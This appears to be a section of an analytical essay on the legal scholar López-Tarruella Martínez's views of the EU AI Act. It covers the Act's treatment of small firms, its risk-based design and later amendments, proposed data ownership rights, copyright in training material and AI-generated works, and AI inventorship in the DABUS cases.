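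### Do the rules treat small firms like large ones?

López-Tarruella Martínez criticises the Act for applying to all companies regardless of size. He contrasts it with the Digital Markets Act, which binds only the few large platform companies that the Commission designates as "gatekeepers". The strictest duties in the Digital Services Act likewise apply only to very large platforms and search engines.

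He is right about the main duties. A start-up that sells a hiring program must meet the same requirements on data, documentation and human oversight as Microsoft would. There is a good reason for this, because an applicant whom the program wrongly rejects suffers the same harm whoever made it. But the Act already made several concessions to small firms when he wrote:

- Member states must give them priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies test systems under an authority's supervision, and reduce their fees for conformity assessment, according to the European Commission's *Article 62*.
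- The maximum fine for a small or medium-sized company is the lower of the fixed amount and the percentage of turnover, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* shows. For larger companies it is the higher.
- The smallest companies could follow a simplified version of the required quality management system. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 63 Derogations for Specific Operators* reproduces this original rule, which covered only microenterprises.

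Under the rule on fines, a small company with a turnover of €10 million that breaches a provider's duties faces a maximum fine of €300,000 (3% of turnover) rather than €15 million.

In July 2026 the legislators extended the simplified quality system to all small and medium-sized companies that have no partner or linked enterprises. The European Commission's *Article 63* makes clear that these companies must still meet all the Act's other requirements. López-Tarruella's objection therefore holds for the requirements themselves, but "all companies alike" was an overstatement even in 2025.

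He also draws on the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank. Draghi counted around 100 EU laws focused on technology and wanted small companies exempted from rules that only large ones can comply with. López-Tarruella Martínez cites Draghi's finding that, of the start-ups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 that came to be worth more than a billion dollars, close to 30% moved their headquarters abroad. He fears that lighter rules elsewhere will encourage companies to move their AI development too. However, the figure can't show that the AI Act drives companies away, because the period ends three years before the Act was adopted.

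### Is the Act really based on risk?

The legal scholar Martin Ebers supports regulating AI by risk but argues that important parts of the Act don't do so. A genuinely risk-based law would weigh the harm a system may cause against its benefits. EU law on medical devices, for example, lets a manufacturer justify a residual risk if the benefit to patients outweighs it. The AI Act concentrates on harm, and it is unclear whether an opaque diagnostic system could be justified because it is more accurate than a transparent one.

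Ebers also objects that the legislators fixed the high-risk categories in advance, with little empirical evidence. A tool that only finds duplicate files may fall into a high-risk area, and its provider must then document why it poses no significant risk. He is equally critical of the computing threshold for general-purpose models with systemic risk, because models below it can be just as dangerous. He attributes the threshold partly to French and German lobbying for the start-ups Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

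López-Tarruella Martínez's criticism of the computing-power threshold is convincing, because computing power is a weak indicator of how people will use a model. The case against fixed categories is weaker. A list is crude, but a small company can check whether its product is on it. Assessing every system individually would make the law less predictable, and he already complains that companies find its requirements difficult to interpret.

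Gil Gasiola argues in *Rebuilding the pyramid* that even the familiar four-level pyramid is misleading, because transparency duties apply in parallel with the other levels rather than forming a level of their own. A chatbot that interviews job applicants, for example, can be high-risk and also have to disclose that it is a machine.

Almada and Radu criticise the design on fundamental-rights grounds. Product-safety law works best when someone can estimate how likely and how serious an injury is. Harm to dignity or democracy is harder to measure, so developers may neglect it while they satisfy the technical standards. If other countries copied the Act, they would copy this weakness too, which is the "side effect" in the article's title. On this view, greater influence for the Act abroad would not necessarily serve European values.

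### Keeping the rules up to date

López-Tarruella Martínez also fears that binding rules will become outdated faster than voluntary ones. As an example, he cites the legislators' rush to add the chapter on general-purpose models to the Act. He still thinks the interests at stake justify regulation, provided that it protects them while hindering innovation as little as possible. For this he relies on codes of practice, Commission guidelines, sandboxes, and delegated acts (which let the Commission update parts of the Act without new legislation).

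The code of practice for general-purpose models has worked best so far. Most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models have signed and are implementing it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The 2026 amendments let the AI Office set up a European-level sandbox for certain systems, as NetLaw's *The EU's AI Act Is Already Changing* explains. Guidelines have been slower. The Commission released those on classifying high-risk systems in spring 2026, after the Act's 2 February deadline.

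Delegated acts couldn't solve the largest problem, which was that the harmonised standards were late. Companies were supposed to rely on these standards, which turn the Act's general requirements into technical specifications. The Commission warned in its proposal of November 2025, published by the Council of the EU, that the delay would raise costs and slow innovation. Only the European Parliament and Council could postpone the high-risk duties, which they did in the Digital Omnibus on AI.

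The Omnibus eased the Act less than its reputation suggests, and its main benefit for a small European developer is more time to comply. The AI requirements for machinery will move into the separate machinery regulation, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The high-risk requirements otherwise remain largely in place, and the legislators added two new bans, as Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) notes. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), a critic of overregulation called the changes "more cosmetic than real".

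Marco Almada takes a similar view of the economics in *Mid-Spring Self-Promotion* (2026), an issue of his newsletter AI, Law, and Otter Things. He expects the reform to have limited economic effects and thinks it favours large interests, including major European industries. He also cites Bradford's view that technology laws are only a small part of what hinders innovation in Europe. If she is right, relaxing the AI Act won't bring back many of the companies that López-Tarruella Martínez worries about.

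The Omnibus may matter more abroad. The United States had pressed for a retreat, and CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied relief from steel and aluminium tariffs to further changes in EU digital rules. Almada points out that supporters of regulation in other countries could once ask companies why they couldn't comply there if they could in Europe. Opponents can now reply that Europe tried strict rules and regretted them, even though it postponed most of the high-risk duties before they applied.

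## How does he think intellectual property law should treat data, AI-generated works and AI-generated inventions?

López-Tarruella Martínez thinks the law should make data easy to reuse and protect it only as far as necessary. He opposes a new property right in data and prefers rules that require data holders to give others access. He has written far less about what AI systems produce. In his known writings, he asks who the author of an AI-generated work is but doesn't answer, and he doesn't argue for or against naming an AI system as an inventor.

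### The idea of a data producer's right

In January 2017 the European Commission suggested a new right for the "data producer", meaning the owner or long-term user of a device that records data. The right would let the producer use the device's non-personal data and authorise others to use it. The Commission hoped this would clarify the law and make more machine-generated data available. There would be exceptions, such as access for the manufacturer or for public authorities that manage traffic.

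López-Tarruella Martínez examined the idea in a talk at the Spanish patent office, organised by LES España-Portugal, an association of licensing professionals. The slides are in the association's *Big Data*. He first asked how well existing law protects such data.

Suppose a farmer leases a tractor whose sensors record soil moisture, and the farmer, the manufacturer and a rival maker of farming software all want the readings. Copyright protects the program that analyses the readings, and patents can protect the sensors, but the readings themselves are harder to protect.

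Copyright covers a database only if the selection or arrangement of its contents is the author's own intellectual creation. A log that stores every reading in chronological order involves no creative choice. Even when a database qualifies, copyright protects its structure, not the data in it.

**The EU database right** protects investment instead of creativity. Someone who has invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting a database's contents can stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of them. López-Tarruella Martínez points to two rulings, *Fixtures Marketing* and *British Horseracing Board*, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that investment in obtaining contents covers the cost of finding existing material but not the cost of creating it. A football league therefore cannot count what it spends on scheduling its own matches as investment in obtaining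 contents. When a tractor's sensor measures the soil, it is debatable whether it finds an existing fact or creates new data. Article 43 of the EU's Data Act (2023) has since settled the point for most connected devices by excluding their data from the database right.

**Trade secrets law** protects information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and is subject to reasonable measures to keep it secret. The manufacturer's combined readings from thousands of tractors fit this definition better than a single reading from one field. But the law gives no exclusive right and only prohibits certain conduct, such as obtaining the information unlawfully, so a rival can lawfully measure the same soil independently.

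Contracts can fill some of the gaps in intellectual property protection for data. In *Ryanair* (2015), a price-comparison site had taken flight data from the airline's website against its terms of use. The Court of Justice held that the EU's database directive doesn't apply to a database that neither copyright nor the database right protects, so the directive's guarantees for users don't limit what the owner can put in a contract. For López-Tarruella Martínez, the ruling means that contracts are a lawful and effective way to protect data, but also that they can block uses that intellectual property law would allow. The owner of an unprotected database may even be able to restrict its customers more than the owner of a protected one.

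He concludes that existing law is only partly inadequate, because companies can protect their tools with copyright and patents and their datasets with secrecy and contracts. Fandiño López (2024) likewise finds in *Proteger o no proteger* that nobody can own data as such, although structured or processed data may have indirect protection.

### Why he rejects the new right

Some of his objections concern the design of the right. It is unclear whether the right would cover the machine's raw signals or their meaning. If it covered the meaning, the farmer could come close to owning the fact that a field is dry. Someone would also have to identify the protected data, perhaps through a register or a digital tag. When several connected machines produce data together, it is hard to determine which owner or lessee is the producer. Legislators would also have to decide on the right's duration and on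 exceptions for research, private use and the public interest.

He also doubts that the right would serve a purpose. Intellectual property normally encourages people to create something, but he questions whether anyone would produce more data because of this right, and what intellectual effort would be involved. The tractor's sensors record moisture anyway because the farmer needs to know when to irrigate. The Commission also wanted to encourage trade in data. He replies that companies were using their data in-house, that contracts may be enough for those that want to trade, and that an exclusive right would strengthen companies that already control data in practice.

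This last objection depends on the manufacturer obtaining the right, which the Commission would have given to the farmer. A farmer who kept it could take the readings to a rival software company, which would weaken the manufacturer. But a manufacturer with enough bargaining power could make farmers sign the right away in the lease, and the new right would then have the effect López-Tarruella Martínez feared.

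### Access instead of ownership

He preferred to promote innovation through access to data. Competition law can already force a dominant company to share data that is essential for a new product or market, as in the *Magill*, *IMS Health* and *Microsoft* cases. Some sectors have their own access rules, such as those for payment services and vehicle repair information. He also discussed model contracts, control of unfair terms between businesses, and paid access on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

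The EU later took much the same route. The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets users of connected products obtain the data and pass it to another company. It also has rules on fair terms for access and on unfair contract terms that one business imposes on another. But it keeps part of the producer's right, since a manufacturer needs a contract with the user before using the device's non-personal data. This gives the farmer some control over the manufacturer without creating a property right that would bind everyone else.

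### The 2021 book

*Propiedad intelectual e innovación basada en los datos* extends the argument from machine data to all digital information, including personal data. Pedro de Miguel Asensio, whose work on the AI Act often agrees with López-Tarruella's, describes the book in his review (2022).

The book distinguishes businesses that keep their data secret from those that publish it. For secret data, López-Tarruella Martínez relies mainly on trade secrets law. He finds patents of limited use, even though a patent on a process sometimes extends to what the process produces. Copyright or the database right may protect published material, and where neither applies, he turns to contracts and unfair competition law. He warns that EU law risks overprotecting information on the internet, particularly because it keeps adding "related rights", which protect performers, producers and investors instead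 of authors.

His guiding principle is that data should be "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". He applies it to data in the public domain, data under open licences, data published on proprietary terms and undisclosed data. He considers competition law too limited for undisclosed data, and thinks this justifies the EU's move towards specific duties to give access. The principle is a useful starting point, but it doesn't settle how much closure is necessary. A tractor manufacturer, for example, will argue that it needs a good deal of secrecy to recover what it spent on sensors.

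De Miguel Asensio calls the book pioneering and rigorous, and praises it for going beyond description. His review is a good guide to the book's contents, but he raises no objections and doesn't test its arguments.

López-Tarruella Martínez applies the same preference for openness to public bodies in a chapter of Valero Torrijos and Martínez Gutiérrez's *Datos abiertos y reutilización de la información del sector público* (2022). Public bodies in Spain release data under many different licences, which creates legal uncertainty and makes datasets hard to combine lawfully. He proposes a single open government licence.

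### Copyright in training material

Developers copy large numbers of protected works to train language models. In the EU, the main copyright rules for this copying are two exceptions for text and data mining in a 2019 directive. For scientific research, research organisations and cultural heritage institutions may mine works they can lawfully access, and rights holders can't opt out. Anyone else may mine works they can lawfully access, including for profit, unless the rights holder has reserved the right to mine them.

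When López-Tarruella Martínez explained these exceptions in Madrid in April 2024, he also called for a Spanish model that Latin American countries could follow, according to OEI's *Iberoamérica deberá regularizar la IA en bloque para proteger a los artistas* (2024). The press release gives no details of the model, and Spain has little room for one of its own because it must implement the directive. At the same event, Mercedes Morán Ruiz, a lawyer at CEDRO, which manages reproduction rights for authors and publishers, said she wanted a standard way to reserve rights, so that developers would know when a work was off limits and rights holders could trust that their opt-out would be respected.

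By 2026 he was putting more weight on creators. In their introduction to the special issue on AI and culture, he, Evangelio Llorca and a third colleague argue that legislators will have to adapt intellectual property law to keep protecting creators' interests, without harming other interests more than strictly necessary. They count more than fifty lawsuits over training material and list licensing agreements, including OpenAI's with the Spanish media group Prisa and Universal Music's with the music generator Udio. The introduction starts from the risk of too little protection, whereas the 2021 book warned about too much. The two positions are compatible, since both accept only necessary restrictions, but neither settles whether a company should have to pay for the novels it trains on.

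The introduction also contrasts the European exceptions with Japan's, which covers any use that isn't for enjoying the work itself. A developer may therefore be free to copy a Spanish novel for training in Japan even though it would have to respect the author's opt-out in Spain. Esteban de la Rosa and Fernández-Molina (2024) point out that anyone who mines texts across borders must determine which law applies before they can know whether they infringe copyright. According to Gardeñes Santiago's summary, De Miguel Asensio answers that the usual territorial rule holds even for AI, and that for works exploited online it leads to the law of the country that receives them.

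Territoriality can defeat a claim about training. Getty Images dropped the training part of its London case against Stability AI in 2025 because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom.

The AI Act tries to narrow this gap. Providers of general-purpose models must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs, and must publish a summary of their training content. According to a recital, these duties apply to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the training took place. *Reglament d'intel·ligència artificial i drets d'autor* (Rubí Puig, 2024) examines the duties. López-Tarruella Martínez doesn't discuss them in his 2025 article on the Act. He only reports Bradford's argument that training systems solely on data from outside Europe to avoid EU rules would make little commercial sense for a company selling worldwide.

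### Works made with AI

The EU's general test for copyright is whether a work is the author's own intellectual creation, as in the database directive. The Court of Justice requires free and creative choices that express the author's personality, and it applied this test to furniture in *Mio and konektra* in December 2025. With AI, it is hard to say how much choice a person makes by writing a prompt.

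López-Tarruella Martínez comes closest to the question in a paper on virtual worlds, *A European Regulatory Framework for the Metaverse* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and López-Tarruella Martínez, 2024). They expect users to build much of the content with tools the platforms provide. It may be unclear who the joint owners are when several people work together, or who the author is when the tools use AI. They call for new ways of managing rights, and say that the terms of use of centralised platforms should distribute value fairly. Such terms would settle who gets paid, but not whether copyright exists. A contract between a platform and its users can't stop an outsider from copying an image that no copyright protects. The paper comes from the Meta-backed chair, and Meta runs its own virtual world, though they state that the research was completely independent.

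The 2026 introduction calls authorship one of the most exciting controversies in the field. It doesn't choose between the special right in Salazar Reyes-Zumeta's *La inteligencia artificial generativa* (2026) and the public-domain position in Ramos-Zaga's *Obras generadas por inteligencia artificial y dominio público* (2026). Geiregat, a copyright scholar at Ghent University, predicts that courts will decide case by case and will protect some works that people make only by writing prompts.

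In the patent office talk, López-Tarruella asked what intellectual effort could justify a right in machine-generated data such as sensor readings. One could raise the same question against a special right for a picture that a model made from a one-line prompt, but he may think differently about creative work.

### AI systems as inventors

The main test case on inventors is DABUS, an AI system that the American computer scientist Stephen Thaler named as the inventor in patent applications around the world. Sánchez García notes that Thaler owns the copyright in its source code and operates the computer it runs on. The European Patent Office's Legal Board of Appeal rejected the European applications in December 2021 because an inventor must be a person with legal capacity. *Quem inventa?* (Sáez Álvarez, 2025) compares decisions in several jurisdictions and concludes that current law still requires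 human or legal personality.

López-Tarruella Martínez has no known text on DABUS. In the patent office talk he discusses patents only as protection for sensors and other devices, and doesn't say whether an AI system could be named as the inventor of one. In *Inteligencia artificial y derecho de patente* (2025), Alberto Casado Cerviño, a former vice-president of the European Patent Office, argues that intellectual property rights can and should protect creations developed by AI. Such protection doesn't require the law to recognise a machine as an inventor. In 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted an application that named Thaler as the inventor and mentioned that he had prompted DABUS to create the invention.
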